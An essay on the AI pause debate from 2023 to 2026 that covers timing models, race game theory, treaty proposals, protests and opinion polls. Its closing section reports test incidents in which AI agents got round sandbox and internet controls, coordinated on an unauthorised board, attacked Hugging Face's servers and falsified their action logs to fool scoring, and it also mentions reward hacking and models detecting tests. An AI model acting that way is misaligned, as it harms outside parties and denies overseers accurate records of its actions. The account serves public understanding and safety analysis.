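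Acemoglu and Lensman's argument is about using AI, so it supports keeping new models out of hospitals or power grids until they have a track record elsewhere. It supports a halt in training less strongly. It is also weaker for dangers that people can discover only by using the technology, because they would learn little about those dangers by waiting.

The strongest case for speed comes from Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to spread the fear of it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he considers only the interests of people who are alive now, nearly all of whom will die of ageing or disease if nothing changes. He therefore compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die. If it went well, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a young adult, and people would live about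 1,400 years on average. They can expect about 40 more years without it. Counting only years of life, going ahead beats never going ahead as long as

(1 − P) × 1,400 > 40

where P is the probability that it kills everyone. This holds for any P below about 97 per cent.

That figure compares building superintelligence now with never building it, which hardly anyone who asked for a pause wanted. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.7 per cent of the world's population. If everyone who survives until superintelligence gets a very long life, a year's delay would deprive people now alive of roughly 0.7 per cent of the total benefit. By the break-even rule, even someone who shares Bostrom's assumptions should wait a year if that lowers the risk by more than about 0.7 percentage points.

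Bostrom's results also allow for waiting while safety research is progressing quickly. In many of his cases, the best plan is to develop the capability fast and then pause briefly before full use, when researchers have the actual system to study. If each additional century of life is worth less to people than the last, they should accept less risk and wait longer. Giving more weight to the worst off shortens the wait, because the old and the sick have the least time left. Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

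The answer changes completely if people who don't yet exist also count. Bostrom himself made that case in a 2003 essay, *Astronomical Waste*, and estimated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. In the rule, c then falls from 0.7 per cent to about a billionth, because extinction would deprive all future generations of their lives, whereas a delay harms only the earliest of them. Most people probably hold a view between these two, and on such a view a short pause that worked would require a fairly small sacrifice.

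### Would a pause backfire?

Nora Belrose, then a researcher at EleutherAI, a non-profit that studies language models, argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (September 2023) that a pause would probably raise the risk. She wrote that safety researchers learn by testing the most capable models and seeing what goes wrong. Without new models they would go back to theorising, which she thought had produced little of use in the years before language models. She also expected a realistic pause to have loopholes and leave out some countries, so that research would move to people who cared less about safety. She thought a truly global pause would require a frightening degree of surveillance and force.

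Belrose's argument from feedback is persuasive against a long pause, since much of what researchers know about how AI agents misbehave comes from models that did not exist in 2023. The argument is weaker against a six-month pause, because nobody was close to understanding GPT-4 at that point and researchers could have kept studying it. Belrose was also fairly optimistic that existing training methods would keep more capable models under control. That is harder to believe after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, though it isn't clear that a pause would have prevented the break-in.

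Her other main objection was capability overhang, the sudden release of progress that has built up during a pause. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives figures that show how large the jump might be. Estimates of how fast better methods reduce the computation needed for a given level of capability range from 3 to 60 times a year, or 1.7 to 7.7 times over six months. The first training run after a six-month pause would therefore be as good as one 1.7 to 7.7 times its size before the pause, even with the same chips.

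Whether that makes a pause harmful depends on what one compares it with. Without the pause, companies would have used the better methods as they arrived, so an overhang lets them catch up with where they would have been anyway but can't easily carry them further. People would lose the chance to learn from the intermediate models, however. That would be dangerous if the first model after the pause was also the first one able to do serious harm, and much less so otherwise. In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts looked for overhangs in the history of other technologies and found no convincing example, but his search doesn't settle much because few technologies have gone through a comparable pause.

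A pause can also slow the progress that adds to the overhang. Companies learn a good deal about how to improve their methods from large training runs, and investors would buy fewer chips if nobody could use them for the next big model. But an agreement that limits only the size of training runs will leave much of the research unrestricted. Anyone who wants a pause of more than a few months has to either accept an overhang or call for restrictions on research itself, a far more intrusive demand than the one in the 2023 letter.

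Rivals are a more serious problem. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did nothing to stop others, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. They want a halt, so they have no reason to understate what a national one would achieve. If one country pauses for longer than its rivals need to catch up, it holds back its own companies without delaying superintelligence much further.

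### When two rivals would both stop

Critics of a moratorium often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. Each country would prefer that both stop, but each gains by carrying on whatever the other does, so both carry on. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is true only while governments think losing control of AI would be less terrible than losing the race. The paper has not been peer reviewed, though its mathematics is simple enough to check, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute.

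Two states each choose to race or to pause. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. At W = 1 the loser gets nothing, and at W = 0 it makes no difference who wins. If the winner raced, there is a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which both states lose C. If the winner paused, there is no risk of catastrophe. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, and the improvement is larger when the outcome depends more on who is ahead and less on luck.

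A state whose rival is pausing does best to pause as well if

C ≥ W ÷ (1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × L − 1

Here s is the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe (0.85), L is the state's chance of losing if both do the same thing, and B is the speed gained by racing. B equals (1 − s) ÷ σ, where σ is the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. If the rival is racing, the condition for pausing is stricter:

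C ≥ s × W ÷ (1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × L − 1

The table applies these two formulas to a few cases. The first three use values of W and σ that Roussel and colleagues also use.

| Case | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Even race, winner takes all (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Same, but a smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Same as the first, but more uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
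| Same as the first, but racing carries a 5% risk | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Same as the first, for a state with a 25% chance of winning | 2.9 | 13.8 |

In the first case, two governments will both race if they think a catastrophe would be less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. If they think it would be more than 8.9 times as bad, each will pause whatever the other does. Between those values, each wants to do what the other does, so both racing and both pausing are stable, and which one happens depends on trust. A government is in this middle range if it thinks the death of its whole population would be three or four times as bad as winning would be good, which doesn't seem a demanding condition.

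The usual objection, that no state would ever want to stop, is therefore too strong. The harder problem is to convince each government that the danger is real and that the other has stopped. The fourth row shows how much belief in the danger matters. If officials think racing carries a risk of 5 per cent instead of 15, they need to dread the catastrophe nearly twice as much before they will join a pause. The last row shows that the country behind is more reluctant to pause, because racing offers it a chance to catch up. A large American lead would therefore make China harder to persuade.

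Some of the model's assumptions favour a moratorium. In the model, pausing removes all the danger, but in reality a state could spend years on safety research and still get it wrong. There are only two players, who move once and face no elections or corporate lobbying. Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would make a joint pause harder.

The paper's least convincing claim is that governments are moving towards the range where a pause makes sense. The evidence for it is open letters, opinion polls and official steps such as President Biden's order of October 2023, which his successor had revoked more than a year before the paper appeared. Growing public worry doesn't show that either government would rather lose the race than risk losing control.

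### Enforcing a pause

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, have written the most detailed plan for maintaining a pause. They drafted a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would last until developers can build superintelligence safely. They think this might take decades.

The treaty would sort training runs by the total number of arithmetic operations:

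- **Above 10²⁴:** forbidden.
- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴:** allowed with approval and monitoring.
- **Below 10²²:** free.

The upper limit is a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 1047. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, which is above the limit, so nobody could train such a model again. People could keep using the models they already have.

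To check compliance, governments would have to find the world's AI chips and move them into monitored data centres. Outside these centres, nobody could keep together more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, a set that cost about half a million dollars in 2025. Intelligence agencies would look for hidden chips by tracking sales records and electricity use, and inspectors would have access to the hardware. Some research on better training methods would become illegal, because it would gradually make the limits ineffective. Countries that broke the rules would face sanctions and, if necessary, attempts to disrupt their projects.

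This addresses the two weaknesses that critics found in the 2023 letter, its vague threshold and lack of verification, but would sacrifice much more. Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would give up useful AI, end the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, risk leaks of secret information and create some opportunities for authoritarian governments, and that the political will for it doesn't exist. If each year of delay loses 2 per cent of what is at stake, a 20-year halt would have to lower the risk by 40 percentage points to be worthwhile. It makes sense to people who think superintelligence built with present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. To someone who shares the median researcher's estimate of 10 per cent, it makes sense only if each year of delay loses less than half a per cent of what is at stake, and even then the halt would have to remove nearly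 all the danger.

The treaty's supporters begin by arguing that a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable. This shows that governments should do something substantial, but it doesn't by itself justify a treaty lasting decades. Governments still have to compare such a treaty with milder measures, such as licences and mandatory testing, that might remove much of the same risk.

Barnett, who works at the same institute, asks for less. He worries that governments may one day decide on a halt and find that it has become impossible. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which are hard to hide, but running it takes only a few. Once a dangerous model exists, its developer can't prove to other countries that it has deleted every copy. Better training methods also make a halt harder to enforce. If they cut the computation needed to a third each year, a model that takes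 10²⁶ operations to train today will fit under the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ in a little over four years. If they cut it to a sixtieth each year, that will take about 13 months.

Barnett recommends that governments track AI chips, require new ones to report their location, keep chip production in a few countries, and pay for research into telling training apart from ordinary use. None of this would stop anyone from building AI, but the measures are meant to give governments the means to limit it. Barnett concedes that nobody knows where the point of no return lies and takes this as a reason to act early, although the same reasoning would apply at any date. His case is stronger for measures that are cheap and have other uses, such as chip tracking, which also helps stop smuggling. His suggestion to discourage chip sales to small buyers, so that they rent from big cloud companies instead, is more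 doubtful because it would benefit companies that critics already suspect of wanting regulatory capture.

Inspection is the hardest part of both plans. A monitor has to tell whether a chip is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions, and each side has to trust the result. Barnett takes some hope from the nuclear arms treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors into sensitive sites, though missiles are easier to count than computations.

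A proposal from October 2026 for a "hardwired" pause would get round this by relying on inference-only chips, which can run finished models but can't train new ones. Inspectors would need to check what kind of chips a data centre contains, but could worry less about what the data centre is doing. People would keep the AI services they use, so the yearly cost of the delay would be fairly low.

Inference-only chips would not affect the millions of ordinary chips already in use, which governments would still have to find and either monitor or replace. Nor would they prevent the danger that worries Barnett most, because a finished model that can do AI research could run on them and help invent better methods. A pause of this kind would therefore have to begin before companies had built such a model. It would also be slow to undo, since developers would need new hardware before they could train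 again. That would discourage a government from abandoning the pause on a whim, but it would also make the pause expensive to end if the danger turned out to be small.

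## 2025: calls for a prohibition, and public support for limits

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a 30-word statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would have no fixed end date and would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence will be safe and controllable, and until there is "strong public buy-in". That autumn, a bestselling book made a similar demand, protesters held hunger strikes outside two AI companies, and a White House official accused Anthropic of spreading fear for profit. Polls found that most Americans wanted AI to slow down, though the size of the majority depended heavily on the question asked.

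### From a pause to a prohibition

The 2023 pause letter would have stopped companies from training models they were already planning. The 2025 statement concerns systems that nobody had built, so a company could have complied at first without cancelling anything. But nobody can tell in advance which training run will produce superintelligence, so a government enforcing the ban would have to restrict something it can measure, such as the size of training runs, and would want to set the limit well below the size it considers dangerous. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, for example, would forbid anyone to train another DeepSeek-R1. A ban on superintelligence could therefore become much broader than it first appears, and signatories did not have to say whether they would accept that.

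Readers disagreed about the statement's scope from the start. A signatory writing in Asia Times took it to mean that superintelligence research should stop, although the text mentions only development. The Future of Life Institute's own definitions of superintelligence also differ. The statement's website describes AI that can outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks". Hardin's press release lowers this to "most cognitive tasks", which a system might achieve years earlier.

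The burden of proof also changed. The 2023 letter set a minimum length for the pause, and on one reading companies could have resumed once that period was over. Under the 2025 statement, development would remain illegal until those in favor of it had convinced both scientists and the public. The ban could continue even then, because the statement sets conditions for lifting it but doesn't require lifting it once they are met.

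"Broad scientific consensus" is a demanding condition, because AI researchers' estimates of the danger differ so widely that the field could take decades to agree. Drug companies also have to prove that their products are safe, but they can start by testing a drug on a few volunteers, while nobody could run a small trial of a superintelligence that might escape.

The second condition is just as vague. The statement doesn't specify which country's public has to agree, or whether a poll would be enough to show agreement.

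### Who signed, and what the press noticed

The signatories included Bengio, Hinton and Russell, five Nobel laureates and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Steve Bannon, a former strategist to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, both signed. Evangelical leaders, an adviser to the Pope on AI, and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan also signed. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who had all signed the extinction statement, did not sign this one.

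Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety, and reported more than 50,000 signatures. By July 2026 there were 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The mix of signatories is good evidence that worry about superintelligence was not confined to one party or profession. It is much weaker evidence that superintelligence is dangerous, since some signatories, such as Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, have no special knowledge of the subject.

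The signatories also disagreed about whether superintelligence should ever exist. Bengio wrote about what researchers must learn to "safely advance toward superintelligence". The actor Stephen Fry saw "simply no need" for it, and Johnnie Moore, one of the evangelical leaders, called creating it immoral. Bengio would presumably be glad if the conditions for lifting the ban were met, but Moore might still want it to continue.

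Most of the coverage led with the celebrities. The headline of *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (O'Brien, 2025) said they wanted a ban on superintelligence "before it destroys the world". The statement itself doesn't mention destruction, though its introduction puts "potential human extinction" last in a list that starts with people becoming economically obsolete. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) used pictures of Harry, Bannon and the rapper will.i.am, and called superintelligence "hypothetical". The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* treated the statement as a sequel to the 2023 letter. The institute's own press release had also put Bannon, Richard Branson and several actors near the top.

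The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, objected that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", as Roussel and colleagues report. It pointed out that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a plan to pursue superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. This is a strong objection to an American ban that China doesn't join. The statement doesn't propose such a ban, but it also doesn't explain how to get China to join one.

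### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

A month earlier, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which became a New York Times bestseller. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher and colleagues wrote their treaty.

Engineers train modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until its answers score well, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line. They don't know what goals, if any, it has acquired. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sweet food because sugar provides energy. People then invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. They argue that an AI could similarly end up wanting something that only accompanied good behaviour during training. If it were much cleverer than people, it could take the resources they need to live.

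They demand a worldwide halt, including a ban on research into more efficient AI methods. Nobody could own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. As a last resort, governments would have to be willing to destroy a data centre that broke the rules, as Yudkowsky argued in 2023.

Reviews were sharply divided. The Guardian's was favourable, but Jacob Aron, in New Scientist, found the arguments superficially appealing but fatally flawed, and Adam Becker, in The Atlantic, accused such writers of helping AI companies by making their products seem almighty. The philosopher William MacAskill, who takes the risk of extinction seriously, made a more useful criticism. He thought the comparison with evolution was weak because AI developers can test a system, look inside it and retrain it when it misbehaves, which evolution could not do. He also thought the book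 relied too heavily on the assumption that a sudden jump in capability would leave no time for corrections.

MacAskill's criticism undermines the certainty in the title, though it doesn't refute the claim that an AI could acquire the wrong goals. The harshest parts of the demand depend on that certainty, as they did in Yudkowsky's 2023 essay.

### Blockades and hunger strikes

PauseAI and Stop AI, two protest groups that reports often mentioned together, had different aims. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in the Netherlands in 2023. It wants an international treaty to pause the training of the most powerful general AI systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. It uses only lawful protest. Stop AI, founded in California in 2024, wants a permanent ban on AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Its members blocked the entrance to OpenAI's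 offices in San Francisco, and police arrested several of them.

PauseAI's most effective protest in 2025 had a much smaller demand. In June, several dozen people held a mock trial outside Google DeepMind's London office. They said Google had broken a promise it made at an international summit in 2024 when it released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March without promptly publishing details of its safety tests. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter making the same complaint. Google said it was meeting its commitments. Anyone could check the dates, and a company could have met the protesters' demand without halting anything, so it would be odd to call this protest alarmist.

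In September, Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and demanded that the company stop racing to build more powerful AI. Michaël Trazzi began another hunger strike outside Google DeepMind and asked its head, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that the company would release no more frontier models if the other leading companies agreed to do the same. Neither company gave in. Journalists were at least as interested in the men as in their demands. The Verge, for example, opened its report with how Reichstadter was feeling on his 17th day without food.

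In November, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a threat that it linked to someone who had been involved with Stop AI. The group said the person was no longer a member and that it remained committed to non-violence.

Experiments on other movements suggest that such tactics have mixed effects. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff found that people who read about extreme protests, such as blocking roads, became less supportive of the movement because they identified less with the protesters. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Simpson, Willer and Feinberg had participants read about a moderate group and a more radical one in the same movement, either animal rights or climate. The moderate group gained support when the other group used radical tactics, because it looked more reasonable by comparison.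 It did not gain support when only the other group's aims were radical.

If the results from animal and climate activism also hold for AI, the blockades may have reduced support for Stop AI while making the Future of Life Institute look moderate, whereas a radical book would not have made the institute look moderate. But the results may not apply to AI, because people already had opinions about animals and the climate, and many have hardly thought about superintelligence.

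### Sacks accuses Anthropic of fear-mongering

On 13 October 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, published the essay *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*. He described a child who is afraid of shapes in the dark and turns on the light to find a pile of clothes. With AI, he argued, people turn on the light and find "a real and mysterious creature". He cited an old experiment in which an AI learned to play a boat-racing game for points. It never finished the race, because it scored more by circling and hitting the same targets while its boat was on fire. He also reported that Anthropic's newest model showed many more signs of detecting when people were testing it.

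The next day David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a "frenzy" of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups. A month earlier, Anthropic had endorsed California's SB 53.

Clark told a reporter that he found the attack perplexing. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, replied on 21 October that the company would prefer a single federal standard but had supported SB 53 because Congress had not passed one. He added that the law spared smaller companies and that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers.

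Amodei was more convincing on regulatory capture, since SB 53, like SB 1047 before it, was poorly suited to shutting out small competitors. Sacks could still object that state laws tend to grow, or that 50 different ones would burden everyone, but those objections are about regulation in general and don't depend on anyone at Anthropic being insincere.

Clark was also accused of fear-mongering. "Creature" is a loaded word for a computer program, and people who object to talk of digital minds had reason to dislike it. His factual claims were more modest, and they relied on test results that Anthropic had published. Uuk and colleagues later reviewed studies of slightly older models that leaned the other way, so one company's results for one newer model did not settle the question. Clark wanted companies to listen more to the public and share more information, not to pause development, and even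 a small risk would justify those requests.

### Polls on the pause letter

Sacks was defending a policy that most Americans seemed to dislike. Every poll about a slowdown since the pause letter had found more support than opposition, but the margins varied widely. The table shows three results from 2023, the first and third taken from a comparison by AI Impacts. The last column excludes people who were neutral or had no opinion.

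| Pollster | Proposal | Support | Oppose | Support among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | A six-month pause on some kinds of AI development | 80% | 19% | 81% |
| Rethink Priorities | A temporary pause on some types of AI development | 51% | 25% | 67% |
| YouGov for the AI Policy Institute | "A legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research" | 49% | 25% | 66% |

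Rethink Priorities, a think tank, polled 2,444 adults on 14 April 2023, partly to repeat an earlier YouGov poll. According to *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023), a fifth of the public was neutral, whereas nearly everyone in the YouGov poll in the first row chose a side. Leaving out the undecided cuts the gap between the first two rows from 29 points to 14, so about half of it may be due to people who had no firm view.

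The AI Policy Institute, which favours a cautious approach to AI, also sponsored a YouGov poll of 1,001 voters in July 2023. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that 72 per cent preferred to slow down AI development and 8 per cent to speed it up. Support for slowing down was 23 points higher than support for the legally enforced pause, which the same pollster measured for the same sponsor. Slowing down may be easier to support because it sounds sensible and commits nobody to a law that has to be enforced.

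*AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* found support for regulations and bans to slow AI. The Sentience Institute, a non-profit that studies attitudes to AI and other minds, runs the survey. In 2023, two years before the Future of Life Institute asked for a prohibition, 63 per cent of respondents supported a ban on AI smarter than humans.

### Questions that help the answer along

Some later polls worded their options in a way that strongly favoured one answer. In June 2024, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,040 Americans whether they preferred "a careful controlled approach", which would keep dangerous tools from terrorists, or moving "as fast as possible" so that the US would be the first country with extremely powerful AI. According to TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*, 75 per cent of both Democrats and Republicans chose the careful approach. Neither option suited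 a person who wanted both fairly fast progress and protection from terrorists. The institute's director, Daniel Colson, admitted that people did not see stopping AI development as an option.

Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a similar result from a pollster with no stake in the matter. In December 2025, eight in ten of 1,001 registered voters favoured a careful approach, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Two months later, the Future of Life Institute polled 1,004 likely voters, also using pairs of opposing statements. Its *New Poll* (2026) reports that more than eight in ten backed human oversight of AI.

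Other poll questions suggest specific fears to respondents. In September 2025, Bullfinch Group's *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), which the campaign group Demand Progress published, asked whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous", giving biological and nuclear weapons and blackmail as examples. Surprisingly, 17 per cent answered no, although such uses are obviously possible. Sixty-three per cent answered yes, and 20 per cent were unsure.

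### The poll behind the prohibition

The Future of Life Institute released a larger poll with its statement. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes an online survey of 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October. Before answering, respondents read that "superhuman AI" would far exceed the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks, and that many researchers thought it could follow human-level AI within months or even weeks. They also read that supporters expected enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks. This introduction was balanced about benefits and risks, but it included no objection to the disputed idea of a rapid jump in capability.

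Sixty-four per cent of respondents thought that superhuman AI should never be developed, or should be developed only after people had confirmed that it could be controlled and made safe. That group included 30 per cent who chose "never". Another 16 per cent wanted companies to develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible.

In Hardin's press release, Max Tegmark presented this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He counted everyone except the 5 per cent who had answered "as quickly as possible", so his figure includes people who were unsure and about 11 per cent who were content with normal business development. The 64 per cent figure is a much fairer summary and is large enough to support his point.

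The poll also asked people which approaches to advanced AI they supported, and they could support more than one. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 73 per cent supported "slow, heavily regulated" development and 64 per cent supported an "immediate pause" until advanced AI was proven safe. At least 37 per cent therefore supported both, although development can't continue slowly during a pause. Among those who worked in AI, heavy regulation was the most popular approach, yet more than half also supported unrestricted development. Many respondents were probably agreeing with anything that sounded reasonable.

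Answers to another question suggest that some respondents were confused. Two-thirds said the potential extinction of humanity was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, but 23 per cent called it a bad reason. They may have thought extinction too unlikely to matter, or misread the double negative.

Bryson Gillette reports that people who knew more about AI were more worried. Of those who scored high on a test of what AI can already do, 79 per cent considered extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48 per cent of those who scored low. But the test marked respondents correct for saying that existing AI can deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown. Anyone who believes this is likely to be worried, so the score partly measures worry. People who described themselves as experts were more open than others to letting the companies decide.

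### 2026: too fast, but don't stop

In 2026, several pollsters without a position on AI safety asked about the pace of AI. Fox News asked about its use, and the others asked about its development or progress. The table gives their results.

| Date | Pollster | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Fox News | about 60% | about 30% | 6% |
| February | Pew Research Center | 63% | 19% | 2% |
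| May | Economist/YouGov | 71% | not reported | not reported |
| October (published) | AP-NORC | 64% | 27% | 8% |

The figures come from Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026), Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), and Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* covers 1,005 registered voters.

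Opinion seems to have hardly changed between February and October, even though AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July and company heads began calling for a slower pace in September. The questions differed, and Pew counted 16 per cent as "not sure" while AP-NORC's three answers cover nearly everyone. These differences would hide a small change but probably not a large one. Other measures became more negative. In the Bentley-Gallup survey, the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31 per cent in 2025 to nearly 40 per cent, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. Gallup (2026) found the shift strongest among young adults, after two years of improving attitudes.

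The poll closest to the idea of pacing is YouGov's for CBS News, which surveyed 2,051 adults on 16–18 September 2026. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that more people wanted to slow AI down than to stop it, and that very few wanted to stop it completely. This is consistent with the 30 per cent in the Future of Life Institute's poll who would never allow superhuman AI, because CBS News asked about AI as a whole, and someone can want better medical software without wanting superintelligence.

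### What the majorities were worried about

People can think AI is moving too fast without fearing extinction. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten wanted the government to make sure that AI stays under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who took part, mentioned *The Terminator*, but his main concern was that self-driving trucks would take his job. Polls on extinction don't show a clear rise in concern, although Roussel and colleagues cite polls as evidence that the world is becoming more afraid of losing control of AI. They report that 43 per cent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about extinction in a 2023 YouGov poll, while the Future of Life Institute cites 37 per cent from another YouGov poll in March 2025.

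AI also seemed remote to many people. In a YouGov (2026) survey of 1,099 adults between 31 March and 2 April, 46 per cent expected AI to affect society negatively, but only 28 per cent expected negative effects on their own lives, and 19 per cent thought it would affect them a lot. Three-quarters wanted more regulation. When Gallup asked Americans in 2023 to name the country's most important problem, without suggesting any answers, hardly anyone mentioned AI. People can sincerely tell a pollster that they support a pause and never think about it when they vote. Their answers about such remote subjects also change easily with the wording of the question. AI may seem less remote now, since data centres became an issue in the 2026 midterm elections.

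These majorities do not show that the public is in a moral panic. The polls measure how many people are worried, not whether their worry is excessive, and the wish to slow AI has lasted since 2023. The polls also do not show that a pause or ban would be proportionate. Hardly any included a question about how much medical progress or income people would give up for one, and respondents had no way of knowing whether a ban would work. The polls do help in judging whether the statement's second condition, strong public buy-in, was met. Only 16 per cent wanted superhuman AI developed under normal business conditions or faster, so it was not met, at least in the United States.

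Americans also disagreed about who should impose limits. In Fox News's December poll, 28 per cent wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26 per cent the states and 24 per cent Congress. In the CBS News poll, most people wanted AI to slow down, but most also thought that the United States must develop it faster than China, and both would be possible only if China slowed down too.

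## January to August 2026: incidents with AI agents and the employees' letter

Until 2026, people who warned that AI systems might act against their developers' wishes relied on theory and laboratory tests. Uuk and colleagues gave none of those tests a high rating for how well its results would carry over to real use. In July and August 2026, three AI companies and a British government institute disclosed that AI agents (models that can use software tools and work through long tasks on their own) had targeted real companies or people while being tested on their hacking skills. On 28 July, amid these disclosures, more than a thousand employees of AI companies published the letter *Pacing the Frontier*.

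### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking problems. To solve one, an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of characters called a flag. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how both restrictions failed. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the agents' records on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI risks.

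OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the problems, and some problems were impossible because of mistakes in the test. Agents that got stuck rarely stopped and instead looked for ways to cheat. On the evening of 8 July, one left a request for help where others could read it. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. They ran their own code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

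According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scoring worked. Early reports, such as Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, had said they broke in to steal the answers. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had already worked out how to produce the correct flag for any problem. But they had read a published description of ExploitGym and assumed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack didn't help them.

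Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably outside their task. One held back for that reason, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO". A few refused to take part, and one wrote that the others' conduct was "clearly unethical". Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions to fool the scoring program. About 7 per cent of the records that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained small falsifications of this kind. That is worrying because developers rely on the same records to find out what an agent has done.

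OpenAI was slow to notice any of this. One of its teams had seen an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand what was happening. Hugging Face detected the break-in itself and announced it on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and was told they had already been cancelled.

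The outside investigation had limits. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove confidential information, and the three investigators left much of the reading to AI agents they called "often-unreliable". But the investigators took no fee and said they had disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. The main facts are also embarrassing for OpenAI, so the company is unlikely to have shaped them to look good.

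### Anthropic's and AISI's tests

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. Two days later Anthropic began searching the records of its own tests for similar incidents, and it published the results on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found its own case on 28 July and described it in its August *Incident Report* (2026).

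| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Blocked, but agents got round the controls | On by mistake, though the models had been told it was off | On by design |
| Safeguards used in public products | Reduced | Off | Filters against hacking off |
| Scale | About 700 agents in one attack | 6 of 141,006 test runs | 10 of 122 test runs |
| Most serious result | Access to Hugging Face's servers and some private data | Access to a company's database and login credentials | A failed attempt to plant malicious code in public software |
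| First to notice | Hugging Face | Anthropic, when it reviewed old records | AISI's general security monitoring |

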